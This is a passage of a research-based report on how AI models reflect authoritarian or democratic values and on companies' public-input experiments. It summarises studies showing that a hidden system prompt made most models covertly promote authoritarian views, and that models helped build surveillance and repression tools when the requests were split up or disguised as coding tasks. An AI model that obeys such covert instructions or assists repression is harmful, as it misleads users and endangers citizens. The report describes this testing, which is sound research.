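In each format, Einwiller and colleagues calculated the share of answers that took the authoritarian side. This share ranged from 18% to 53% on the closed questions, where random answers would have given about 45%, and from 0.5% to 7.7% on the realistic tasks.

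They then compared how 14 finished models ranked in the different formats. The correlation with realistic tasks was 0.01 for closed questions and 0.65 for open questions, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. With so few models, both figures are uncertain, and the true correlation for closed questions could plausibly be anywhere between −0.47 and 0.61. The small American model Olmo 3 took the authoritarian side on 53% of closed questions and in 1.4% of realistic tasks. For Grok 4.1 Fast, from Elon Musk's American company xAI, the figures were 29% and 7.7%. A ministry that used closed questions to pick the less authoritarian of the two would therefore have picked Grok, which took the authoritarian side more often in realistic tasks.

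There are several possible reasons. A closed question forces a model to take a position on a bare statement, while a policy statement leaves room for objections and context. The questionnaires are also public, so developers may have trained their models on them, deliberately or not. On some questionnaires, answers that correlate in people did not correlate in the models, which suggests that the questions were not measuring one underlying attitude.

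Realistic tests have a weakness of their own, because somebody has to judge free text. In the open format, the three judges together caught only 38% of the authoritarian answers and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. Einwiller and colleagues corrected for this with a formula, in which p̂ is the share of answers the judges flagged, TPR is the share of authoritarian answers they caught and FPR is the share of other answers they flagged by mistake:

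p = (p̂ − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the judges flagged 10% of a model's answers, the corrected estimate would be (0.10 − 0.03) / (0.38 − 0.03), or 20%. Dividing by 0.35 also magnifies every error. The estimate for GigaChat, a Russian model, was 79%, with a range of 52% to 100%. The judge for the realistic tasks made far fewer false alarms, but it learned from fewer than 300 answers, labelled by a small group of annotators with a shared cultural background.

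### The language of the question

All eight models in the F-scale test scored higher in Mandarin than in English, but the difference was statistically significant for only four: Claude, Llama, GPT-4o and Ministral. Piedrahita and colleagues found something similar when they asked about politicians. They adapted 39 opinion-poll questions, such as whether one approves of a leader's handling of the economy, and asked them about the leaders of 197 countries. They rescaled the answers linearly from a range of 1 to 4 to a range of −1 (hostile) to +1 (favourable).

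Every model rated the leaders of democracies higher on average than authoritarian leaders, in both English and Mandarin. The gap was smaller in Mandarin for most models, though not for Gemini or Grok, and Grok refused 68% of the questions in Mandarin. DeepSeek's average rating for authoritarian leaders was 0.02 in English and 0.15 in Mandarin, while its average for democratic leaders was 0.20 in both.

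The ratings depend on V-Dem's classification of each country at the time, and V-Dem counted wartime Ukraine as an electoral autocracy. A favourable rating of President Zelensky therefore made a model appear to favour authoritarian leaders. Approval of a leader is also weak evidence of political values, because someone can approve of an autocrat's road-building and still want him out of power.

In a third test, Piedrahita and colleagues asked each model to name role models for 222 nationalities. Politicians made up 38% of the names in English, and 36% of these politicians were authoritarian. In Mandarin the figures were 45% and 42%. The lists included Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad. Some models probably treated "role model" as meaning a famous person. In a smaller check on 20 countries, adding a definition that stressed good conduct usually lowered the share of authoritarian politicians,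 but never to zero. In DeepSeek's English answers, the share fell from 33% to 19%.

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) investigated why language matters. Governments that control the press publish a lot of free text, and companies train models on text from the open web. Waight and colleagues compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of such text, with about 730,000 articles that Chinese authorities had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with those articles, which is about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so filtering out official websites would leave most of them in.

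To see whether scripted articles change a model's answers, researchers gave Llama 2, a small open-weights model, further training on them. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is. A version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country whose system reflects "people's democracy", the Communist Party's own phrase.

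Waight and colleagues could not retrain commercial models, so they looked for the same effect in the models' answers. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers to questions about China, one in Chinese and one in English, after translation into a single language. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the Chinese government in 75.3% of cases. For questions about other subjects, the figure was about 50%, as expected by chance. Larger models showed the effect more strongly than smaller ones from the same company.

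They then tested the models on 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. In countries with less press freedom, ChatGPT and Claude models described the government more favourably in the country's own language than in English. In those with the most press freedom, the models showed little difference or were slightly more favourable in English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for the newer GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

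The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, and people who write in Chinese may write more favorably about China than people who write in English even without state influence. The training experiment partly answers this objection, because scripted articles had a larger effect than other Chinese news on the same topics and dates. However, nobody outside the companies knows how closely the experiment resembles the companies' own training.

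If Waight and colleagues are right, you can't tell much from a company's nationality about where its model's ideas come from. An American model can pick up an autocracy's account of itself without anyone in America intending it, and speakers of that country's language will see it most. The risk is probably greatest in languages with little independent writing online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, estimates that state media's share of web data is as high as 17.8% for Uyghur. One remedy is to train models on locally chosen text, as Taiwan has done with its government-backed TAIDE model.

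### Hidden instructions and disguised requests

A company or ministry that offers a chatbot usually gives the model standing instructions, called a system prompt, that users never see. Einwiller and colleagues wrote one that told 17 models to promote authoritarian views secretly. It made 15 of them more authoritarian, and most went from disagreeing with authoritarian statements to agreeing with them. Grok 4.1 Fast and Google's Gemini 3 Flash changed most. The effect was also very large on realistic tasks. Of the other two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused outright, and the Russian YandexGPT 5 hardly changed its answers, which the researchers could not explain.

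These results weaken the case for relying on a model's country of origin. A short text that anyone could write shifted most of the American models, and one of the two models it did not shift was Russian. A foreign government that runs a customised American chatbot might be able to write such a text unless the supplier stops it. OpenAI's rules for localised versions are partly meant to prevent this.

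Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* came closer to testing the companies' promises by asking models to help with authoritarian projects, such as mass surveillance, disinformation and targeting a company's critics. In March 2026 Hall gave five models 138 scenarios in six forms, from open requests to requests hidden in computer code. He counted a model as resisting if it refused or meaningfully opposed the harmful part.

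Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. For example, DeepSeek designed a "Civic Responsibility Score" that rewarded citizens for sharing government content and punished them for joining unauthorised protests. When Hall spread a request over several messages, DeepSeek always complied, while Claude and GPT-5.4 still never did.

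When Hall asked for small changes to existing software that plainly served a repressive purpose, all five models complied almost every time, and the differences between them nearly disappeared. GPT-5.4 repaired a social credit database without asking what it was for, and Claude added record-keeping to a system that gave worse answers to people the system had identified as critics of a company. Claude sometimes raised concerns while doing the work, and once it refused to improve code for finding and disrupting dissidents. An official who wants to build a surveillance system would probably give a model the work as a series of programming tasks, so Claude's compliance falls seriously short of the conduct that Anthropic promises.

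Other AI models graded the answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample of the grades against human raters. He also tested only one Chinese model, DeepSeek, so he can conclude that it is compliant but not that Chinese models in general are.

Hall also finds it hard to say what a good result would be, because the same request might serve ordinary administration in one country and repression in another, and the model often cannot tell which. If it refuses, a private company's rules have overruled an official who may answer to an elected government. He thinks models should at least be able to recognise what they are helping to build, and that democratic institutions, regulation and contracts should settle what they do about it. A model that always refused would score well on democratic values in behaviour, but could leave voters' representatives with less control over how their administration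 uses AI.

### Where the model was made

On the F-scale, where higher scores are more authoritarian, the five American models average 2.4 in English and 2.8 in Mandarin, and the two Chinese models average 2.6 and 3.0. The American models score 0.2 or 0.3 points lower than the Chinese ones, but their own average is about 0.4 higher in Mandarin than in English. The American models can differ from one another by more than either of these gaps. Claude and Llama, for example, are 0.9 points apart in English and 1.7 in Mandarin. When asked about leaders in English, the Chinese models separated democrats from autocrats more sharply than four of the five American models did.

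AuAu's realistic tasks gave similar results. The share of authoritarian answers averaged just under 4% for the two Chinese models and for the two European ones, and about 2.5% for the four Russian models and the six finished American ones. Grok had the highest share of all, 7.7%, and without it the American average would be 1.3%. Einwiller and colleagues conclude that a model's origin does not predict how authoritarian it is. With two to six models from each place, they could have missed a moderate difference, but probably not a large and consistent one.

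Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, found that a model's origin matters. In late 2024 they asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden, in up to six languages. In a new conversation, each model then rated how positively its own description portrayed the person. This method avoids asking models directly about their opinions, and asking who somebody is resembles what ordinary users do.

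Western models described people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups relatively favourably. Models from Arab countries were relatively critical of the same people, and differed more from the other models than the Chinese or Russian ones did. The American models also differed clearly from one another over progressive values, and Chinese models aimed at foreign users differed clearly from those aimed at domestic users. Buyl and colleagues measured only how the models differ and take no position on which is neutral. So a model could be closer than its rivals to human rights campaigners in their results and still be unreliable on human rights.

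These findings conflict less than they seem to. Einwiller and colleagues asked all their questions in English and included no Arab models. Buyl and colleagues questioned each model only in the languages it officially supports, so their average for YandexGPT, for example, comes from Russian and English alone. They acknowledge that origin and language are hard to separate. Some of the apparent effect of the developer's country may come from the languages a model has learned from, and a Russian model that looks moderate in English may not look moderate in Russian.

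The two studies also leave out the law, which is the most obvious reason to expect a difference. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, distinguish the censorship that China's rules require from biases that a model picks up from its training data. Einwiller and colleagues cite Pan and Xu's work as evidence of censorship in some models. Questionnaires on authoritarian attitudes would miss this censorship, because a model can reject every statement about obedience and strong leaders and still decline to discuss Tiananmen Square. So the similar AuAu scores are not evidence that Chinese models are free to discuss what the Chinese government forbids.

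Two of the studies tested DeepSeek V3.2, and how it compared with Claude models depended on the type of test. On AuAu's closed questions, it took the authoritarian side 26% of the time, only slightly more often than Claude Haiku 4.5 (23%). But DeepSeek V3.2 complied with most of Hall's direct requests, while a larger Claude model complied with none.

Developers have since replaced many of the models in these studies, and a model's behaviour can change from one version to the next. A model's country of origin is therefore useful mainly for a first guess about its behaviour, and it is a better guide to censorship than to general political attitudes. A government that wants to know whether a chatbot will criticise those in power has to test the version it intends to use, in its citizens' language and with all the hidden instructions the chatbot will be given.

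## Experiments in giving the public a say

A model's answers depend partly on rules its developer wrote, and since 2023 several developers have asked the public what those rules should be. Anthropic and OpenAI each consulted about a thousand people at a time, and Meta held what it calls Community Forums. These are the companies' main attempts at democratic input. Each company kept the final decision, so the exercises differ mostly in how much effect the public's answers had.

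### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models with a method called Constitutional AI. By 2023, its staff had written a list of 58 principles, which they called a constitution. For each prompt in training, a second model compares two answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, and Claude learns to give answers of that kind. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) prefers this to training on the judgements of hired raters, because anyone can read the principles and argue about them. But in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic acknowledged that the method gave its own employees an outsized role in choosing Claude's values.

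Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which organises public deliberation about AI, therefore asked 1,002 American adults to help write a second constitution. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the steps:

1. A survey company recruited people to match the adult population by age, gender, income and region. Screening questions admitted only those who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it. In trials without the screening, many people had submitted nonsense.
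2. Participants used Polis, an online tool, to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. The researchers supplied the first 21. After 30 votes, participants could add statements of their own. They contributed 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes.
3. CIP removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and statements that training could not put into effect, which left 275.
4. The researchers kept the statements that had the most support across different groups of voters.
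5. They merged similar statements and reworded them for training, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This produced 75 principles.

The fourth step determined which opinions counted. Polis sorts voters into groups by how they vote, and here it found two, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed, multiplied by the share of the second:

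score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 79% of all participants then support it, but its score is 0.95 × 0.50, or 0.475, which is below the cut-off of 0.723, so it would fail. Huang and colleagues chose that cut-off to give the public constitution as many separate ideas as Anthropic's, which had 95.

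*Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process a kind of majority rule, but this description is only partly accurate, because a large minority could block a statement. However, the score protects a minority only if its members vote alike on enough statements to form a group. For example, if forty members of a small religion were split between the two groups, they could all object to a statement and barely change its score.

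### How different were the rules and the models?

Huang and colleagues estimated that the two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public put more weight on objectivity, balanced information and the needs of people with disabilities. Anthropic's list had rules with no close match in the public's, such as not appearing to have medical expertise. Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) described the overlap as a sign of how removed Silicon Valley can be from everyone else.

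The figure only weakly supports that reading, because the researchers put few of Anthropic's principles to a vote. Only seven of the 21 starting statements drew on them. One did warn against appearing to give professional advice, such as medical advice, and it did not become a principle. But none covered Anthropic's rule that answers should be unobjectionable if shared with children, so that rule may be missing from the public's list only because nobody proposed it. The votes on the 275 statements suggest broad agreement among the participants themselves, with a gap of about 75 percentage points between those who agreed and those who disagreed on the typical statement.

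Anthropic then trained two small models that were identical except for their constitutions:

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding, share correct | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics, share correct | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score from human raters | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score from human raters | 0 | 22 |
| Stereotypes about nine social categories | Weaker in all nine | Stronger in all nine |

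An Elo score summarises how often raters prefer one model to another. A lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of comparisons, and Huang and colleagues describe this lead as only just statistically significant. The clearest gain was the fall in stereotyping, which was especially large for disability. This fits the public's emphasis.

The models also behaved differently on contested subjects. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it was real, while the other answered that it had no view. But the public model appears to have declined more often on questions of political opinion. Its answers to opinion polls were two or three percentage points less similar to those of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, than the other model's were. Both models were slightly closer to liberals than to conservatives. The public constitution's call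 for objectivity seems to have made its model more likely to state facts and less likely to give political opinions.

These examples come from prompts that the researchers wrote to bring out differences, so they don't show how often ordinary users would notice any. *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows each principle. Some principles are too vague to follow easily, such as choosing the "most acceptable" response, or the one with "the least jealousy towards humans". The participants had seen no examples of how a model behaves, which probably contributed to the vagueness. One principle favours the "least scary" response, and the public model refused to tell a scary story to a user who asked for one.

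Some decisions outside the constitution mattered more than the researchers expected. An early version of the model answered "hey" by apologising for its "inappropriate and harmful" earlier responses, because the training rewarded harmlessness too heavily. Anthropic's engineers corrected the balance themselves. The public had written the principles but had no part in deciding how strongly training would apply them or what the model should do when two of them conflicted.

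None of this put the public constitution into a product, though Anthropic later used a clause from it, on disability rights, to train models that it released. Participants might have expected more, because their instructions described the rules as ones "which we will use to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior".

### OpenAI's grants and its survey

In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), OpenAI invited outside teams to run its first experiments with democratic processes for deciding what rules AI should follow. It defined such a process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates, and decides in a transparent way. Nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries competed for ten grants of $100,000. Each team had to involve at least 500 people. OpenAI suggested questions about model behaviour, such as whether an assistant should offer emotional support or how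 it should treat the views of public figures. It said the results would not bind it, "at least for now".

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes sessions that combined discussion, voting and AI tools that helped to draft policies. It reports that 75% to 81% of participants supported the resulting guidelines, and that support was at least 70% to 75% in every group by age, gender, religion, race, education and party. Even the American guidelines on vaccine information had more than 72% support among Democrats, among independents and among Republicans.

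OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) also reports problems. Many teams found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. People recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI, and more optimistic people tended to be more enthusiastic about how models behave. A team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, struggled to transcribe discussions because speech recognition worked poorly in languages such as Tagalog and Hiligaynon. OpenAI responded by setting up a Collective Alignment team to collect public input and build it into its models.

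That work led to a larger exercise on OpenAI's Model Spec. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with about 1,000 people, and in August OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported the main results. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. Participants did not read the Model Spec itself.

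OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and found that people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreement was concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure depends on how the model interpreted the Model Spec. OpenAI warns that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced that interpretation, which could make the Model Spec look closer to public opinion than it is.

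OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into rules. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted amendments and kept those that raised the agreement score. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted amendments by hand. The researcher inferred that people would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. Staff then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI accepted a change on political content for broad audiences, but declined to allow erotica for adults or political content tailored to particular groups.

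OpenAI refused because permissive rules might enable political manipulation on a large scale, and because people who ranked single answers had not had to think about children's safety. But the survey was then not a democratic process by OpenAI's own 2023 definition, since the participants neither exchanged opinions nor decided anything. A follow-up on OpenAI's alignment blog reused the prompts and let people write and weigh their own criteria for a good answer, but nobody saw anyone else's. In 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it was still investing in such feedback. No frontier lab appears to have repeated Anthropic's experiment with a whole constitution on a model it released.

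### Grading the exercises

Ovadya and colleagues measure how much power a company has handed over with their Democracy Levels, which start at level 0, where the company decides alone. They judge separately whether a process is good enough to deserve more power, based on its quality (for example, whether participants were representative and well informed, and whether they deliberated), the company's ability and willingness to commit itself, and public trust. A poor process whose decisions are binding could be worse than none, because it would commit the company to a bad decision.

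They place Anthropic's exercise at the transition from level 0 to level 1, because the public's answers informed the company but Anthropic had not decided in advance how it would edit, accept or reject them. Setting those rules beforehand could have raised the exercise to level 2, and promising to adopt the result could have raised it to level 3. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's survey is at level 1, because staff chose among the proposals after seeing them. OpenAI also wrote that changes were less likely for rules with higher priority in the Model Spec, so the public had the least influence over the most powerful rules.

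| Test | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | A cross-section of Americans who followed AI | English readers in 19 countries |
| What they knew | General statements, without examples of a model's behaviour | Concrete answers, without the wider trade-offs |
| Whether they deliberated | They voted on each other's statements but held no discussion | They worked alone |
| What they produced | The text of rules, which the researchers edited | Rankings, from which OpenAI inferred rules |
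| What the company promised beforehand | No procedure for adopting the result | No procedure for adopting the result |
| What changed in products | One clause used in training | Changes to the Model Spec |
| Level | 1 | 1 |

Anthropic's exercise was more like law-making than OpenAI's survey, because people proposed rules and voted on them. The survey only recorded preferences, but it probably did more to change the rules of a widely used product. A company can evidently act on a survey and leave a constitution unused, so the form of a consultation is a poor guide to its effect.

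Meta intends its Community Forums on AI to be representative, but they only inform its policies and products, so Ovadya and colleagues put them at level 1. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on its platforms, can overrule the company in individual cases. Ovadya and colleagues put those rulings at level 4, although the board was not designed to represent the public. Meta has therefore bound itself to an outside body's decisions, but has chosen not to do so for a representative body.

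### Did the public choose liberal rules?

Americans in Anthropic's exercise agreed with many liberal principles, including privacy, respect for human autonomy and acceptance of people of every race, religion and sexual orientation. But Anthropic had supplied the most explicit statements of rights. The public principles on human rights, universal equality and torture closely follow three of the starting statements, all taken from the company's constitution. Huang and colleagues think the starting statements made little difference overall, because participants added so many others. On rights, however, the votes show only that both groups accepted statements the researchers had given them.

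Two other starting statements, that the AI should support democracy and that it should protect free speech even when the content might be harmful or offensive, did not become principles. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) shows that the company's own list includes freedom of expression, assembly and religion, and the right to take part in government, while the public list includes only "freedom" in general. The public list also includes a preference for the response that is "as law abiding as possible", which in an autocracy could mean complying with censorship.

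This doesn't mean that the participants opposed free speech or democracy. Each statement needed strong support from both groups, and someone who wanted a neutral AI might have thought that supporting democracy meant taking sides. Two broader statements failed because the groups didn't agree on them. One put the common good ahead of individual rights, and the other put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The moderators also removed a proposal to keep people with a criminal record from using AI, so its absence from the list isn't evidence that the public rejected it.

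The grant projects produced a clearer conflict. In every session, the Collective Dialogues team found a small group who thought it was wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason. Majority voting led to restrictions that these people strongly opposed, and only a rule protecting the right to ask would have satisfied them.

In OpenAI's survey, the public seems to have been more permissive than the company, at least on erotica and tailored political content. The two methods may draw out different attitudes. Someone voting on a general rule may picture the worst thing an AI could write and vote for caution, while someone comparing four actual answers may choose the one that helps. The samples also differed, so no single exercise can settle whether "the public" wants freer models. A company that says it has followed the public's values has usually also chosen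 the method for measuring them.

### Who keeps the power, and what nobody asks

The most common objection is that these companies are free to ignore the results. OpenAI did reject some of what people wanted in its survey. Those decisions may have been wise, but they were made by staff who answer to OpenAI. Critics such as Lovely also object that participants can influence how a model behaves but not whether anyone should build it. Anthropic, for example, asked for rules for a chatbot it was already making. In its call for proposals, OpenAI acknowledged that questions about economic effects and the distribution of benefits could also be decided democratically, but it limited the grants to model behaviour, partly because it could test the results there.

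Ovadya and colleagues see a stronger moral case for a democratic decision when it affects people outside the organisation, when those people can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify holding one. The question of how friendly a chatbot should be meets these conditions weakly, because a user who dislikes one chatbot can often try another. The question of how safe a powerful model must be before its release meets them well, because an accident could harm people who never used it. Yet the companies have mostly consulted the public on questions closer to the one about friendliness.

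Public agencies have the same difficulty with people who want no system at all. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, studied 22 documents about three American cases: software that scores the risk of child maltreatment in Allegheny County, police surveillance in Detroit, and a law on surveillance technology in Oakland. They argue that officials record participation as attendance figures and coded comments, and that a demand not to deploy a system doesn't fit either form. In Detroit, the authorities documented a formal process that changed nothing.

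Pandey and Saxena conclude that legal force alone won't solve the problem, because legally required consultation still involves paperwork. The three cases were chosen for their differences, so they can't show how common the problem is. In Oakland, however, where residents had one of the country's strongest legal rights to take part, participation partly avoided it. This suggests that legal force helps, even though the law has an exception for urgent circumstances that its own organisers saw as a loophole.

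Governments can also ask the public about laws instead of products. Stanford's *National deliberation AI policies* describes a deliberation on Colorado's law governing AI that makes decisions about people, with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. The organisers compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people, respectively, which helps separate the effect of deliberation from other changes in opinion. Anthropic's exercise had no such comparison. The Colorado deliberation also dealt more directly with the use of power, because legislators can impose a law on companies that dislike it.

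The people who run the companies' exercises reply that these are first steps. Huang and colleagues call their work "highly imperfect" and hope it will lead to many more experiments. CIP had described it as a pilot of one method among several. OpenAI presented its grants as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute. There were also technical obstacles. Anthropic doubted that its team could have trained the models without working closely with the inventors of Constitutional AI. Ovadya and colleagues add that companies know more about their systems than legislators do and can act faster.

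This was a good reply in 2023, when nobody knew whether a model trained on the public's rules would work. It is weaker now because Anthropic's experiment settled that question and companies have still gone no further than level 1. If a company published, before consulting anyone, the grounds on which it may amend or veto the result, it would reach level 2 without giving up control. If the next exercises still lack that step, the reason is probably reluctance to share power rather than inexperience.

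### Landemore's global assembly

In September 2026, the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposed that a citizens' assembly, rather than AI companies, set the pace of frontier AI. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026) calls for the assembly to be representative of humanity's diversity and independent of both frontier labs and national governments. OpenAI had thanked Landemore for her help with its 2023 grants, and Taiwan has held citizen deliberations on AI. The proposal came eleven days after Amodei called for slowing frontier AI development.

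Landemore and Tang argue that agreement among chief executives cannot stop the race, because it is part of a larger contest between Washington and Beijing. Each government fears that the other will gain if it slows down, and the labs use that fear to resist binding rules. Axios had described the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is best for each whatever the others do. Landemore and Tang think it is closer to a "stag hunt". In Rousseau's story, hunters can catch a stag only if everyone cooperates, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Each hunter prefers the stag and settles for a hare only if he expects the others to leave.

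Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 3 to each lab, racing is worth 2 whatever the rival does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. A lab that thinks its rival will slow down with probability p can expect 3p from slowing down too, so it should slow down if p is greater than two-thirds. Anything that raises its confidence above that point will help. Now suppose racing while the rival slows down is worth 4. The lab should then race however much it trusts its rival, and reassurance won't change that. Landemore and Tang's argument therefore depends on the judgement that a temporary lead is worth less than a safe, shared slowdown. That is plausible if a race could end in disaster for everyone, but a government that doubts the danger will think it is in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice whatever its rival does.

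If they are right about the game, rivals need a way to check on each other and a witness they all believe. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do some of the checking. But Landemore and Tang object that the labs engage these evaluators and set the thresholds they apply, so a rival government has little reason to trust them. An assembly that belonged to neither side might be more credible. It would also avoid both main objections to the companies' exercises, because no lab would control it and it would decide how fast AI should advance.

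Independence would be hard to achieve. If organisers chose 1,000 members in proportion to population, about 350 would come from India and China and about 40 from the United States. The US government might not accept the group's verdict, and Chinese members might fear punishment for contradicting their government. Secret ballots would help protect members when they vote, but not when they speak during deliberation. The grant teams' trouble with Philippine languages also suggests that recruiting and translating for a global group would be slow and expensive.

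The assembly would also need somebody to carry out its decisions. Independence from governments and labs would protect it from their control but leave it unable to give them orders. Its decisions would bind only those who had promised beforehand to obey, as Meta has with the rulings of its Oversight Board. A few labs might make that promise if their rivals did, but the plan needs both the US and Chinese governments, and neither has an obvious reason to commit first.

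## Figures on who uses, controls and profits from AI

Many people can use AI even if few control it or profit from it. More than a billion people use ChatGPT, but developers in the United States and China train nearly all frontier models, and the profits belong to the owners of those developers. A global assembly would have members from nearly every country, while most of the companies it would need to restrain are in these two.

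### Use by country

According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), 17.8% of the world's working-age people used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026. The share was 27.5% in the Global North (the richer countries) and 15.4% in the Global South. By country, it ranged from 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates to 5.7% in Cambodia.

Microsoft estimated these figures from anonymised records of activity on its own software, adjusted for the devices people use in each country, rather than from a survey (Misra, Wang and colleagues, *Measuring AI Diffusion*, 2025). It can observe this activity mainly on Windows computers, and it counts a single visit to an AI tool the same as daily use (Our World in Data, *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*, 2026). Its 2025 data covered 19 tools, including DeepSeek but not Doubao, the popular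 chatbot from China's ByteDance, so China's figure of 16.4% is probably too low. Countries with too little data get a regional average, which is presumably why Ghana, Niger and Nigeria all have exactly 10.1%.

OpenAI and Microsoft disagree about whether poorer countries are catching up in AI use. Microsoft found that the gap in AI use between the global North and South grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.1 in early 2026. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the gap in ChatGPT use is closing, and supports this with a map of changes in countries' ranks, in which Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose the most. But a country can rise in rank by overtaking the countries just above it while the gap between it and the leaders grows.

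OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also finds that use has grown fastest in less developed countries, relative to each group's own level in July 2023. The gap can still widen when this happens. If use rises from 1 person in 1,000 to 20 in a poor country and from 50 to 300 in a rich one, it has grown twentyfold in the poor country and sixfold in the rich one, but the gap has widened from 49 people in 1,000 to 280. By Microsoft's count, the South isn't catching up even in relative terms, since the share of people using AI grew by 18% there over the period and by 20% in the North. The two companies also measure different things. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only individual accounts and leaves out countries where OpenAI doesn't operate.

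Low-income countries have about 8% of the world's people but account for less than 1% of ChatGPT use, according to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026). Even a free chatbot requires internet access, and only 23% of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with 94% in high-income countries, according to figures cited by Giga, a United Nations project that connects schools to the internet.

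Income explains much of the rest. Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher income per person tends to have about 0.7% higher use of Claude, after adjusting for its working-age population. If that held across the whole range of incomes, a country ten times as rich would use Claude about five times as much (10^0.7 ≈ 5). There are exceptions, such as Jordan, where Microsoft estimates AI use at 29.7%, well above the 22.5% in Japan, a richer country.

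Language may also affect AI use. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* says that use is lower where most people speak a language with little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access, and gives Malawi and Laos as examples. Malawi is a poor example because its figure is identical to those of Angola, Madagascar and Mozambique, so it appears to be a regional average. But the language explanation is plausible, and use in South Korea and Japan jumped as models improved in Korean and Japanese.

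People also differ in how much they get from AI. OpenAI measures how much reasoning its models do to answer people's requests, which is greater for harder questions. Among more than 70 countries with many ChatGPT users, the leading countries use three times as much of this reasoning per person as the lagging ones. Microsoft's count of users does not measure this difference.

### Chips, data centres and open weights

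Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware and models, estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters and China had 15%. Germany, Japan and France had very little, so most of the computing power in "the democracies" was in the United States.

That estimate is now old for a fast-growing industry. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it has grown about sixfold since May 2025, so companies installed most of today's capacity after Epoch AI made its estimate. Newer evidence still points to an American lead. The Carnegie Endowment expects America's largest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, out of nearly $1 trillion worldwide. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers*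 estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Control is less concentrated among companies than among countries, at least for now. Epoch AI notes that the top labs don't use much of the world's AI computing power. But OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If both kept growing at those rates, OpenAI's share would rise by a third each year and more than double in three years.

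Countries without large data centres can still gain some control by adapting open-weights models. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), the concentration of AI among a few suppliers makes countries dependent on those suppliers, but it also spares them the billions it costs to build an advanced model.

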